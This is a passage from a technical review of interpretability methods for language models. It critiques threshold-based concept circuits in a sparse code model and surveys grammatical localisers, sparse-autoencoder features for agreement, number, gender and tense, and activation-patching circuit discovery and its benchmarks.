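All 106 concepts had non-empty circuits at all nine settings. Wilam takes this as evidence that the model has dedicated circuitry for each concept, because random sets of units would have an empty intersection. The claim about random sets is correct, since if each unit had an independent one-in-four chance of being active in each context, practically none would be active in all thirty contexts.

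But non-random units can also be uninformative. Some may be active on every piece of Python, for example because of a large constant term, and no number of intersections would remove them. One such unit would be enough to give all 106 concepts a non-empty circuit.

The totals behind the 62.5% suggest that this happened. They are for layer 5 with ε at 0.5 and C at 80%, summed over all the concepts in each group:

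| Group | Concepts | Concept-only | Shared | Whole circuits | Concept fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained keywords | 6 | 10 | 6 | 16 | 62.5% |
| Other keyword constructs | 18 | 32 | 23 | 55 | 58.2% |
| Builtins | 34 | 0 | 36 | 36 | 0.0% |

A single unit that was active on everything would add one shared unit to each concept, for totals of 6, 18 and 34. The actual totals are 6, 23 and 36. Wilam doesn't identify these units, but they would be easy to check because the released files list the members of every circuit.

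If the explanation is right, the results for builtins should be interpreted differently. Wilam describes their circuits as almost entirely driven by the token, because every unit in them is also active on the checkers. That would be true of a unit that responds to the word `print`, but also of a unit that is active on almost any input. With barely more than one unit per builtin, few units could be detecting the word. Wilam does say that the method is designed to remove a builtin's role in any particular construct. Prompts for `print` include loops, imports and function definitions, so very few units can be active in all of them.

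The argument therefore depends on the checkers. A unit that is always active is also active on the checkers, so subtracting B removes it from the concept-only group. After the intersection and this subtraction, 42 units remain across the 24 keyword constructs and none across the 34 builtins. This contrast is evidence of some difference between using a keyword and mentioning it.

The percentages are less informative. The 62.5% is 10 units out of 16 across six concepts, which is fewer than two concept-only units per concept on average. If the checkers had activated one more of those ten, the figure would have been 56%. The denominator also includes always-active units. Removing one from each circuit would raise the self-contained keywords to 100% (10 of 10) and the other keyword constructs to 86% (32 of 37) without changing the model. A layer with many always-active units will have a low concept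 fraction regardless of its other units, and this might fully explain the low fraction in layer 1.

Layer 5 is also unusual at this threshold. The node types average 9.8% over all eight layers, but layer 5 has about 59% (42 of 71 units), so the other seven must average roughly 3%. The abstract's figure of "up to 62.5%" is accurate but describes one layer at one setting.

### What the last token gives away

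Reading only the last token creates another problem, because prompts can end in different ways. Wilam's five example checkers for `break` end in a closing quote, the word "break", the number 5, a closing brace and a closing parenthesis. A real `break` statement with nothing after it always ends in "break".

Suppose a unit only detects the word "break" as the current token. It would be active on every concept prompt that ended with the statement. Among the checkers, it would be active only on the comments, which are about a fifth of them if the five categories are equally common. It would therefore fall below the cut-off for B at 50% or 80% and count as concept-only, even though it is the kind of keyword detector that the checkers are meant to expose.

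At 20% this unit would be on the borderline, so lowering C should move some detectors of this kind into B and reduce the concept fraction. With ε at 0.5 the fraction doesn't fall, which is slight evidence against such detectors dominating the results. The test is weak, though, because a unit active on just under 20% of the checkers would stay out of B.

The layer 0 results suggest the opposite. The first MLP block follows only one round of attention, so its output depends heavily on the current token. Yet the concept fraction for the self-contained keywords is already 8.1% there, before falling to almost zero in layer 1. Different final tokens would produce this early signal without any grammatical processing. The first attention block could also produce it by detecting whether the keyword is inside quotes, so this evidence isn't decisive either.

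The same doubt applies to the finding Wilam considers most likely to generalise. Wilam compared the concept-only sets using the Jaccard index and applied hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups. This grouped `Import`, `ImportFrom`, `Break`, `Continue`, `Pass` and `Assert` together. An import and a `break` have unrelated meanings, but each is a single statement with no indented body, and Wilam concludes that the model organises constructs by their computational structure.

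These six are also the constructs whose keyword is at or near the end of the code. In a `while` loop or a function definition, the body comes between the keyword and the last token. The measurement was therefore taken closer to the keyword for the six, which could explain both why they were grouped together and why their concept fractions were higher than those for loops and function definitions.

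Neither explanation fits perfectly. `return x` is a single statement with no body, and its keyword is close to the end, but Wilam groups `Return` with the constructs that need a body or other parts. Wilam's stated reason is that such constructs can depend on the structure around them, but `break` also depends on a loop around it. Ordinary assignments also have no body, and they aren't in the cluster.

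Wilam's prompt design might rule out the explanation based on position. The script "optionally" added unrelated code before or after the construct. If more than a fifth of the prompts for each combination had code after the construct, a unit that detected only a final "break" would fail the 80% filter. The paper doesn't give this share, but the released data include the text of every prompt, so counting the final tokens would answer the question for the existing results. A new extraction could end every prompt and every checker with the same line, such as `x = 0`, and keep the keyword the same number of tokens from the end.

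The cluster is also weaker than the name "atomicity super-cluster" suggests. When Wilam cuts the tree into four clusters, the six concepts form a single group in layer 3. In later layers, including layer 5, they remain closer to one another than to other concepts but are spread over at least two of the four clusters. Wilam reports no test of how often six arbitrary concepts would group together this well in at least one layer.

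Concepts can also be ranked by the number of layers in which they stand out significantly. `Break` comes first, with three layers out of eight, followed by `ImportFrom` and `Assert`. The other three members of the cluster tie with a wider set of concepts.

It's also unclear which sets the clustering used. Wilam says it used the concept-only sets of all 106 concepts, but a concept-only set requires checkers, and only 58 concepts have them. If the other 48 were included with nothing subtracted, their always-active units would make them resemble one another and differ from every keyword construct, regardless of how the model processes these concepts.

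Wilam's later paper, *What, Where, and How*, finds that the same six constructs behave alike in two larger models, so the result is less likely to be a quirk of one model. However, its measurement also uses only the last token.

### Why a fixed threshold is a problem in dense models

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. A method for comparing models in general use therefore has to work on dense models, where most MLP outputs are never exactly zero. Wilam applied the same steps to two dense models trained on code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, and two of the steps worked differently.

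Every unit above the threshold was active on all 50 variations of a prompt, so filtering on consistency (C) no longer made a difference. Wilam concludes that these units are stable concept detectors, unaffected by changes in variable names and surrounding code. But a unit with a large constant value would also be active on all 50 variations, as would a unit that responded to the last token, if the variations ended in the same way. Measuring stability within one concept's prompts doesn't distinguish these units from one that represents the concept.

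The results also came to depend heavily on ε:

| ε | Sparse model | Dense models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | concept fraction depends on C | circuits contain nearly every unit |
| 0.1 | 8.5% for node types | concept fractions close to zero |
| 0.5 | about 10% for node types | a clear signal, used for all results |

In the sparse model, node types scored above builtins at every setting. In the dense models, only one of the three thresholds gives anything to analyse, and Wilam chose it because structure appeared there. That's a natural way to start exploring, but it leaves the dense models' results without support from other thresholds. Threshold values such as 0.3 or 1 might give a different ranking of the concepts.

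A threshold of 0.5 also doesn't mean the same thing in every model. Suppose that the outputs in a layer follow a bell curve centred on zero. The share of units above 0.5 in absolute value then depends entirely on how wide the curve is:

| Standard deviation of the outputs | Share of units counted as active |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | less than 1 in a million |
| 0.25 | 5% |
| 1 | 62% |
| 5 | 92% |

This width can change without any change in what the model computes. Most current transformers normalise the residual stream before each block reads it, for example by dividing the vector by its root-mean-square size:

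$$\text{norm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}}, \qquad \text{norm}(10x) = \text{norm}(x)$$

Multiplying the initial token vectors and the output of every block by ten would not change a model's predictions, apart from rounding, because the normalisation would cancel the factor. But an MLP output of 0.08 would become 0.8, which is above the threshold, so the model's circuits would be larger. Two models could therefore differ in the size of their circuits, or in the layers where those circuits appear, only because one has larger activations.

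The sparse model partly avoids this because applying a threshold of 0.001 is nearly the same as testing whether a value is zero, and zero multiplied by ten is still zero. The 62.5% result used a threshold of 0.5, which doesn't give this protection.

The dense models show signs of a scale effect. In Qwen's late layers, nearly every unit is above the threshold, which Wilam calls saturation and doesn't treat as meaningful. DeepSeek's circuits for the six self-contained keywords are almost empty until layers 10 to 12. Activations that grow with depth at different rates would produce both patterns. Wilam's probes, simple classifiers trained on the activations, also pick up information about concepts from units below the threshold.

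One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each layer so that a fixed share of its units counts as active on any prompt, much as OpenAI's model keeps the largest quarter. Multiplying all the values by ten would then not change which units count as active, but a layer where little happens would still get its full share of active units. Another remedy is to count a unit as active only when its value clearly differs from its own average on ordinary code. A unit with a large constant value would then no longer count as active on everything, and measuring the difference in the unit's own standard deviations would also deal with differences in scale.

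## Selecting neurons and features by grammatical contrast

A fixed threshold fails in dense models because the size of a unit's output depends on the model's scale. Researchers can instead compare each unit's output on two sets of sentences that differ in grammar, then keep the units whose outputs change most reliably between the sets.

### A localiser borrowed from brain imaging

Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas by scanning people while they read sentences and lists of non-words, then keeping the regions that respond more to the sentences. This contrast is called a functional localiser. AlKhamissi and colleagues applied it to language models and found a subset of units whose ablation significantly impaired performance on linguistic tasks, according to *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025). Kryvosheieva and colleagues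 narrowed the contrast to grammar by comparing the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in BLiMP's 67 sets of minimal pairs.

Their units are the coordinates of the residual stream after each layer. They record every unit's absolute value at the last token of each sentence and score the unit with Welch's t-statistic:

$$t = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{gram}} - \bar{a}_{\text{ungram}}}{\sqrt{s^2_{\text{gram}}/n + s^2_{\text{ungram}}/n}}$$

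Here $\bar{a}$ is the unit's average over $n$ sentences and $s$ is its standard deviation. Suppose a unit averages 2.0 on 1,000 grammatical sentences and 1.8 on their ungrammatical partners, with a standard deviation of 1 in both sets. Its score is 0.2/0.045, or about 4.5. Multiplying all its values by ten would leave the score unchanged, and a unit with a large constant value would score close to zero. Kryvosheieva and colleagues keep the 1% of units with the highest scores, or 870 of 87,040 in Gemma-3-4B.

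The quota is fixed, so every phenomenon gets 870 units, even if the model has no units specialized for it. The size of the set therefore provides no information about the concept. Each layer also adds to the residual stream without replacing it, so the same coordinate can qualify in several successive layers, which makes the 870 units less varied than they seem.

The localiser also uses the last token, which in "These casseroles disgusts Kayla." is the full stop, two words after the error. It therefore finds units that respond differently after the model has read a correct or incorrect verb. These are not necessarily the units that help the model predict the verb, such as the plural detectors at the subject in Pythia-1b.

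### Do the same units recur, and do they matter?

Kryvosheieva and colleagues split each phenomenon's 1,000 pairs in half and ran the localiser on each half. Across seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, the two resulting sets of units overlapped by an average of 63% to 95%, depending on the phenomenon, whereas two random sets would overlap by 1%.

A control repeated the test using only grammatical sentences, half of them randomly labelled "ungrammatical". The overlap fell to 1.03%, so the localiser isn't just picking units with extreme or erratic values. But this control can't rule out units that only detect a word such as "ever", because random labelling also removes the link between the word and the label.

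They also compared the units selected using BLiMP for subject–verb agreement and for filler–gap dependencies (as in questions, where "what" stands for a missing object) with units selected using other collections of sentences. The overlap was significantly above chance, which a quirk of BLiMP's templates would not explain. The choice of contrast still matters. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) applied eight localisers for social reasoning and related abilities to 20 models. It also found reproducible sets of units, but concluded that different localisers may select different sets.

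To test whether the units matter, Kryvosheieva and colleagues located them on one half of the pairs, set them to zero and measured accuracy on the other half:

| Ablation | Selected units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of units, set to zero | 5.3 points lost | 1.0 |
| 1% of units, set to zero | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| 5% of units, set to zero | 15.2 | 12.7 |
| 1% of units, set to an average | 7.9 | 5.8 |

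The selected units did more damage in every comparison, but by only about two points in the last two rows. The last row also uses an unusual average, a single number taken over all units in all layers, so it may not be typical of any particular unit.

The models also differ widely. With 1% of units zeroed, Gemma lost 20.9 points, Mistral 12.7 and DeepSeek only 0.8, while the other four lost between 3.9 and 5.5. Phenomena whose units recurred more reliably didn't show significantly larger losses (the correlation was 0.16), so high overlap between halves is poor evidence that a model depends on the units.

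### Agreement as a category

Kryvosheieva and colleagues next compared the sets for different phenomena. BLiMP has three categories of agreement: determiner–noun ("those chairs"), subject–verb ("the keys are") and anaphor ("Mary hurt herself"). The table gives the average share of units that two phenomena have in common:

| Category | Same category | Other agreement categories | Other grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
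| Determiner–noun | 68.91% | 22.05% | 8.23% |
| Subject–verb | 40.29% | 23.17% | 6.78% |
| Anaphor | 23.10% | 15.26% | 5.72% |

Phenomena in other categories share far fewer units. Those within ellipsis share 13.64% of their units, and those within quantifiers share only 2.14%, which is less than they share with phenomena outside the category. No unit in any model was selected for all 67 phenomena, and the most general one, in Gemma, was selected for 52. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that the models have no general-purpose syntax units, but that agreement is a meaningful category for the models.

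All but a few of these figures are well above the 1% expected by chance. Chance is a weak baseline, though, because ungrammatical sentences have other things in common. For example, they tend to contain a less expected word, so a unit that responds to any surprising word could be selected for many phenomena.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues addressed this with a second control. They replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, checked that the altered sentences were still grammatical, and ran the localiser on the original and altered sentences. The units it selected overlapped with the agreement units by 13.33%. The researchers call this somewhat lower than the overlap between agreement categories and infer that the agreement units mainly capture syntax.

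However, 13.33% is well above the 6–8% that agreement shares with other grammar. By this measure, an agreement error has more in common with a noun swap than with a violation of a different grammatical rule. Some of the overlap between agreement categories is therefore probably a response to changed or unexpected words. Subtracting 13.33% from that overlap leaves 2 to 10 percentage points, with anaphor agreement lowest.

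Sentence form could explain some of the rest. In "Mary hurt himself" the error is in the last word, whereas an error near the start of a long question is many tokens from the end. Phenomena whose errors fall at similar distances from the last token might share units for that reason. Sorting the pairs by this distance before comparing them would show how much it matters. Adding the same words to the end of every sentence wouldn't equalise the distances.

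A separate search of attention and MLP outputs selected mostly MLP units for agreement, and mostly attention units for filler–gap dependencies and words like "ever". Kryvosheieva and colleagues suggest that MLPs are more involved in local dependencies. But an MLP block can't compare two words by itself, so attention must already have brought information about both words together at the last token.

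### Russian, Chinese and other languages

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also tested the localiser in Russian and Chinese, though only in Gemma, and it selected consistent units in both. The two halves of the data shared 66% of their units in Russian and 82% in Chinese, compared with 83% in English. Some agreement categories again shared more units within the category than with other kinds of agreement, but others didn't. Russian subject–predicate agreement, for example, shared 21.4% within the category and about as much with other kinds of agreement.

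Russian and English agreement units overlapped by 9.99%, about twice the overlap between Russian agreement units and units for the rest of English grammar. Chinese and English agreement units overlapped by 2.22%. This low overlap is unsurprising because Chinese verbs don't agree with their subjects, and the Chinese "agreement" tests instead cover pronouns and the match between a noun and its classifier.

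To compare languages on the same grammatical concept, they used subject–verb number agreement from MultiBLiMP. Across pairs drawn from 90 languages, the overlap ranged from zero, as for Tamil and Breton, to 71.84% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech. Among the 57 languages with complete grammatical descriptions, the overlap rose with syntactic similarity (a Spearman correlation of 0.46 over 1,586 pairs).

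Similar languages often share word endings and vocabulary as well as syntax, so this correlation doesn't isolate grammar. The amount of data may also affect the overlap. When one English collection of only 40 sentence pairs was split in half, the units selected from each half barely overlapped. The units selected for a language with few pairs would likewise overlap little with those of any other language.

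### How a sparse autoencoder works

The localiser can only select coordinates that the model already has. If superposition spreads plural number over hundreds of coordinates, each will also respond to other things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives researchers a different set of units to choose from. It has an encoder, which turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list of feature values $f$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from them:

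$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is one feature's direction, with length 1. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, trained SAEs with eight times as many features as the vector has numbers, which for Llama-3-8B means 32,768. A basic SAE learns by minimising

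$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

averaged over many tokens. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second keeps most features at zero. For example, the vector (1, 1) can be 1 unit of the direction (1, 0) plus 1 unit of (0, 1), which gives a penalty of 2λ. It can also be 1.41 units of a single diagonal direction, for a penalty of 1.41λ. If the two values often rise together, the SAE does better by learning the diagonal.

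The penalty also shrinks the feature values. With one feature whose true value is 1 and λ at 0.5, the total is lowest when the feature is set to 0.75. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore used a gated SAE, which computes separately whether a feature is active and how large its value is.

Reconstruction is never perfect, so $x = \hat{x} + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the error. One measure of this error is how much of the model's predictive performance remains when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$, on a scale where setting the vector to zero counts as 0%. Llama-3-8B kept 93% of its performance in English, 85% in Turkish and 81% in Chinese. The SAE was trained mostly on English text, so its features cover the other two languages less completely.

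The error also complicates interventions, because replacing $x$ with an edited reconstruction both changes the chosen feature and deletes $\epsilon$. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, that adding only the change, $W_d(f' - f)$, to the original vector avoids this. They also warn that a model may still represent a concept when the feature for it is inactive, because a more specialised feature can absorb the concept. For instance, a feature for plural nouns might stay at zero on "children" because a feature for that word already carries the plural.

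Nothing in the training objective refers to grammar. Researchers still need a contrast to decide which of the 32,768 features belong to a concept.

### Features that respond to errors

The most direct approach is to apply BLiMP's contrast between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences to features. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (Hardy and Padó, 2026) does this in six models, ranking features by how much more active they are on ungrammatical sentences. If the top-ranked features detect errors, removing them should make ungrammatical sentences more probable without changing the probability of grammatical ones.

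Usually only the first part held. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, removing the top 15 features raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 on average, but it also raised that of grammatical sentences by 0.23. Only one phenomenon in one model met all three of Hardy and Padó's criteria with statistical significance, and they conclude that these features often carry information about general fluency.

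Their third criterion, that removal should affect ungrammatical sentences more, makes the result look somewhat worse than it is. The formula compares the two sentences after ablation without subtracting the preference the model already had. Comparing the changes in their GPT-2 results shows that ungrammatical sentences gained more, or lost less, in 12 of 13 phenomena. The difference was tiny in some cases, such as subject–verb agreement, but clear in others, such as filler–gap dependencies (0.59 against 0.20). The features seem partly specific to errors, which also fits the localiser's mixed results.

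### Features for number, gender and tense

Contrasting grammatical with ungrammatical sentences finds neurons and features that respond to a broken rule. To find a representation of plural number itself, researchers can contrast sentences that contain a plural with sentences that don't. Brinkmann and colleagues did this in 23 languages using the grammatical labels in Universal Dependencies.

One study covering 23 languages trained a linear classifier for each concept and language on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and of Aya-23-8B, a model designed for those languages. It then used gradients to estimate how strongly each SAE feature affected the classifier's output, and kept the top 32. For some concepts, the sets for different languages had a Jaccard index of up to about 0.5. Random sets of 32 features from 32,768 would almost never share one. One feature was among the most influential in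 all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

The sets for different grammatical values, such as past tense and plural number, overlapped by 13.9% on average. Those for masculine gender and singular number overlapped by 40.6%, which makes sense because words like French *il* mark both.

Brinkmann and colleagues then removed every feature that was in the top 32 for at least two languages. The classifiers' performance in Llama fell to 61% on average. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64%, so that quarter accounts for most of the drop. But they had chosen the features for their effect on the classifiers, so some drop was inevitable, and the drop doesn't show that Llama itself uses the features.

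Their translation experiment is a better test of that. They picked one feature per concept by inspecting what activated it, then had the model translate sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. At each new token, they set the feature to a multiple of its highest recorded value and left the reconstruction error in place. Changing a number feature might turn "The scientist discovers" into a sentence about several scientists. The classifiers judged whether the translation had changed in number, gender or tense.

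A single feature was often enough to change the intended property, and other properties rarely changed with it. For some concepts, though, one feature was often not enough. The method needed tuning for each concept and language and sometimes produced nonsense. Brinkmann and colleagues also noticed that some features with a strong effect on the classifier had little effect on the generated text.

These results show that the directions can control number, gender and tense in several languages. They are weaker evidence about what the model normally does, because the directions were often set to values far above any that occur naturally. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which an edit changed a model's answer through a route that was inactive before the edit.

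### What LinguaLens found

Jing and colleagues applied a similar contrast to 145 linguistic phenomena in Llama-3.1-8B, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese, with 50 sentence pairs for each. Their score combines two probabilities. One is how often adding the phenomenon switches a feature on, given that it was off. The other is how often removing the phenomenon switches it off, given that it was on. Suppose that a feature behaves as follows:

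| | Off without the phenomenon | On without it |
|---|---|---|
| On with the phenomenon | 36 pairs | 9 pairs |
| Off with it | 4 pairs | 1 pair |

The first probability is 36/40, or 0.9, and the second is 36/45, or 0.8. Their harmonic mean, 0.85, is the feature's score. GPT-4o then checked the ten highest-scoring features.

The quality of the contrasts varies. One pair removes the plural noun from "I like these books" by changing it to "I like these book", which also makes the sentence ungrammatical. A feature that responds to well-formed sentences could therefore be mistaken for a plural feature.

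Changing the selected features had modest effects. Jing and colleagues raised each feature or set it to zero, and GPT-4o judged whether the phenomenon became more or less prominent in the output. The table gives the share of successful trials, with random features after the slash:

| Feature | Raised | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 12% / 4% | 48% / 44% |
| Linking verb | 52% / 24% | 48% / 40% |
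| Politeness | 60% / 32% | 44% / 20% |
| Simile | 72% / 52% | 48% / 52% |

They conclude that all the features tested have clear causal effects. But with only 50 trials per feature, a gap of four points could easily be due to chance, and removing the simile feature worked less often than removing random ones. They suggest that other features compensate for the removed one, but changing up to four related features in the same layer together hardly increased the effect.

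Chinese and English shared more features for meaning and conversational functions than for morphology and syntax. This seems to conflict with the shared grammatical features that Brinkmann and colleagues found, but Chinese has little inflection, and only 2 of the 24 phenomena compared were morphological.

Jing and colleagues also placed morphology and basic syntax in layers 0 to 2, whereas the units the localiser selected for determiner–noun and subject–verb agreement were concentrated in the final layers. Both results could be right, because a model can detect a plural ending in its first few layers, while the effects of a wrong verb may still be measurable in the final layers at the end of the sentence.

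### Sets of units without connections

All these methods produce sets of neurons or features. For "The keys to the cabinet", a set might include a plural feature at "keys" and another at "cabinet", but it wouldn't show whether the first affects the second or which attention head carries the signal between them. Ablating the whole set doesn't show this either, so researchers need further interventions to find the connections.

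Each set also applies to only one model. Brinkmann and colleagues trained separate SAEs for Llama and Aya, so feature 22,860 in one has no special relation to feature 22,860 in the other. The overlap between languages was largely similar in the two models, but this comparison couldn't show whether the same features were responsible. Even two SAEs trained on the same model may learn different features, so a model may have a feature that its SAE didn't learn.

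## Extracting a circuit by intervention, with subject–verb agreement as the example

Researchers use activation patching to find out how grammatical number gets from "keys" to the verb. They copy a unit's activation from a run on one sentence into a run on another and measure how much the verb prediction changes.

### Patching one head

The method needs two prompts with the same number of tokens, one called clean and the other corrupted. For agreement these could be "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet". Testing one attention head takes three runs:

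1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and note the verb preference.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the head's output at "cabinet" with the saved value. The later layers then work from the altered input as usual.

Some invented logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities:

| Run | "are" | "is" | Difference |
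|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14 | 11 | +3 |
| Corrupted | 11 | 13 | −2 |
| Corrupted, with the head's clean output | 13 | 11.5 | +1.5 |

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{1.5 - (-2)}{3 - (-2)} = 0.7$$

This one head restores 70% of the difference between the two prompts. A head that carried nothing about number would score 0.

Patching in this direction is called denoising. Noising goes the other way, by putting the head's corrupted output into the clean run. Suppose that this lowers the difference from 3 to 2, a loss of only 20%. The two results are compatible if a second head also carries the plural and either one is nearly enough. Denoising shows what is enough to bring back the plural verb, and noising shows what the model can't do without:

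| | Denoising one head | Noising one head |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two heads is enough | restores "are" | changes little |
| Both heads are necessary | changes little | removes "are" |

For agreement, the labels "clean" and "corrupted" are partly a convention, because a prompt like "The key to the cabinet" isn't damaged. Putting a plural value into the singular run is denoising if the plural prompt is the clean one, and noising if the singular prompt is. A test set with equal numbers of singular and plural clean prompts averages the two effects. This could hide a real asymmetry, since adding a plural signal may have a larger or smaller effect than removing one.

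The choice of the second prompt matters more than the labels. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, that this choice largely defines the task. Replacing "keys" with "key" isolates number, while replacing it with "senators" would isolate the identity of the noun, since both words are plural. The same procedure would therefore find different units.

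### Faster estimates for every unit

Testing each of Pythia-1b's 131,072 hidden neurons at each of five tokens would take more than 650,000 runs for a single pair of sentences. There are also far more connections than units.

ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) starts with every connection in place and tries removing them one at a time. If the task metric stays within a set tolerance of the full model's, the connection stays out. Otherwise, ACDC restores it. The remaining connections form the circuit. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit that includes most of these methods, describes this search as greedy pruning. To remove the connection from a neuron to a head, ACDC gives that head the neuron's corrupted value, while everything else that reads the neuron still gets the clean value. The order of removal can change the resulting circuit. If two heads carry the same plural signal, ACDC may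 drop whichever it tries first and keep the other, so the circuit will be missing one of the routes the model uses.

Attribution patching replaces the reruns with an estimate:

$$\text{effect} \approx (a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is a unit's activation and $m$ is the preference for "are" over "is". The gradient measures how quickly $m$ changes when $a$ changes slightly. If a neuron's value is 2 for "keys" and −1 for "key", and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated effect is −1.5. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every unit in the model. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of connections by multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input.

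A gradient is reliable only for small changes. Suppose the preference rises by 1 for each unit of a neuron's value up to 2, then stays flat. The neuron is at 5 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so patching in the corrupted value would lower the preference by 2. But the curve is flat at 5, so the gradient there is zero and EAP gives the neuron a score of zero.

EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients) averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. At 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the average is 0.4. Multiplying this by the change of −5 gives −2, which is correct. A version called EAP-IG-inputs blends the token vectors of the two prompts and runs the model on each blend. EAP-IG-activations instead blends the values inside the model layer by layer, which takes more compute. Arora and colleagues point out a flaw in EAP-IG-inputs,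 which multiplies the average gradient by a unit's total change even though the unit may change unevenly along the way.

RelP (relevance patching; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the attribution formula but replaces the gradient with a term taken from layer-wise relevance propagation. That method divides a model's output among the units below it, one layer at a time, and is designed to keep the total unchanged. In practice, the backward pass treats certain quantities as constants, including the attention weights and the divisor used in normalisation.

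This helps with activation functions such as SiLU, which Llama's MLP blocks use. SiLU computes $x \cdot \sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. At $x = -1.28$ the output is −0.28, SiLU's minimum, so the gradient is zero and no credit passes back to earlier components. RelP treats $\sigma(-1.28)$, about 0.22, as a fixed multiplier and passes credit through it. Llama's MLP blocks also multiply two quantities that depend on the same input, so multiplying the input by the gradient would count it twice. For example, $x \cdot x$ is 9 when $x$ is 3, but the input times the gradient is 3 × 6 = 18. RelP corrects this by halving the gradient at these multiplications.

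Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked the estimates against activation patching on indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching's estimates had a correlation of 0.006 with the true effects, and RelP's had 0.956. The gains were smaller for attention outputs. The researchers summed the scores over each block's output vector, so these correlations don't show how well RelP estimates the effect of a single neuron.

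### Measuring what the circuit preserves

High individual scores don't guarantee that the chosen units work together. The usual test is faithfulness, which compares the circuit $C$ with the full model $M$ and with an empty circuit, in which every unit is ablated:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

If the verb preference is 3.0 in the full model, 0.2 with everything ablated and 2.4 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is (2.4 − 0.2)/(3.0 − 0.2), or 0.79. Completeness is the same ratio measured with the circuit ablated and the rest of the model intact, and should be close to 0.

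Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some units reduce the model's preference for the correct answer. Pythia-1b's agreement circuit has five neurons that favour the wrong verb, and Yao and colleagues found that holding them at their average activations raised the preference for the right verb by about 25%. A circuit without these neurons might therefore outperform the full model. Leaving them out is useful for finding what helps with agreement, but it makes the circuit a worse description of what the model does.

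Mueller and colleagues therefore use two scores, both based on the faithfulness of circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so faithfulness above 1 raises the score. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, so any deviation from 1 increases it, and 0 is best.

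They tested the methods on IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, and EAP-IG-inputs did best on average. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, list scores from a follow-up competition, and Arora and colleagues later added RelP for one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Averaged over that model's five sets of questions:

| Method | CMD | CPR |
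|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| RelP | 0.08 | not reported |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.10 | 1.23 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Attribution patching of whole units, with IG | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Attribution patching of whole units | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Random connections | 0.74 | not reported |

On this model, the three leading methods score almost the same on CMD. EAP-IG-inputs scores well above the others on CPR, partly because its circuits overshoot the full model's behavior. On IOI it scored 2.08, which means its circuits preferred the right name about twice as strongly as the full model did. Circuits built from whole units score badly because the benchmark counts each unit as all of its outgoing connections.

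Actually patching each connection didn't reliably give better results than approximating the effect. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, its CMD was 0.49, compared with 0.02 for EAP-IG-inputs. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples because this method is slow, but they also point out that testing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of changing many together.

In the competition, one team got the highest CPR by combining the scores of several methods, though it tried this only on GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5. Another team got especially strong CMD scores by dropping connections whose effect changed sign when they resampled the examples. In some comparisons, which method does better still depends on the metric. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares JuntaLearner, which accounts for interactions between units, with an earlier method, MAttr. JuntaLearner was far ahead on CMD, while MAttr had the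 higher CPR, mostly from overshooting.

Neither score is very informative about small circuits, because both are areas over the full range of sizes, and half the weight falls on circuits with more than half of the model's connections. A method whose circuits did nothing at 2% of the connections and worked perfectly from 5% upward would get a CMD of about 0.035, as good as the best methods in the benchmark.

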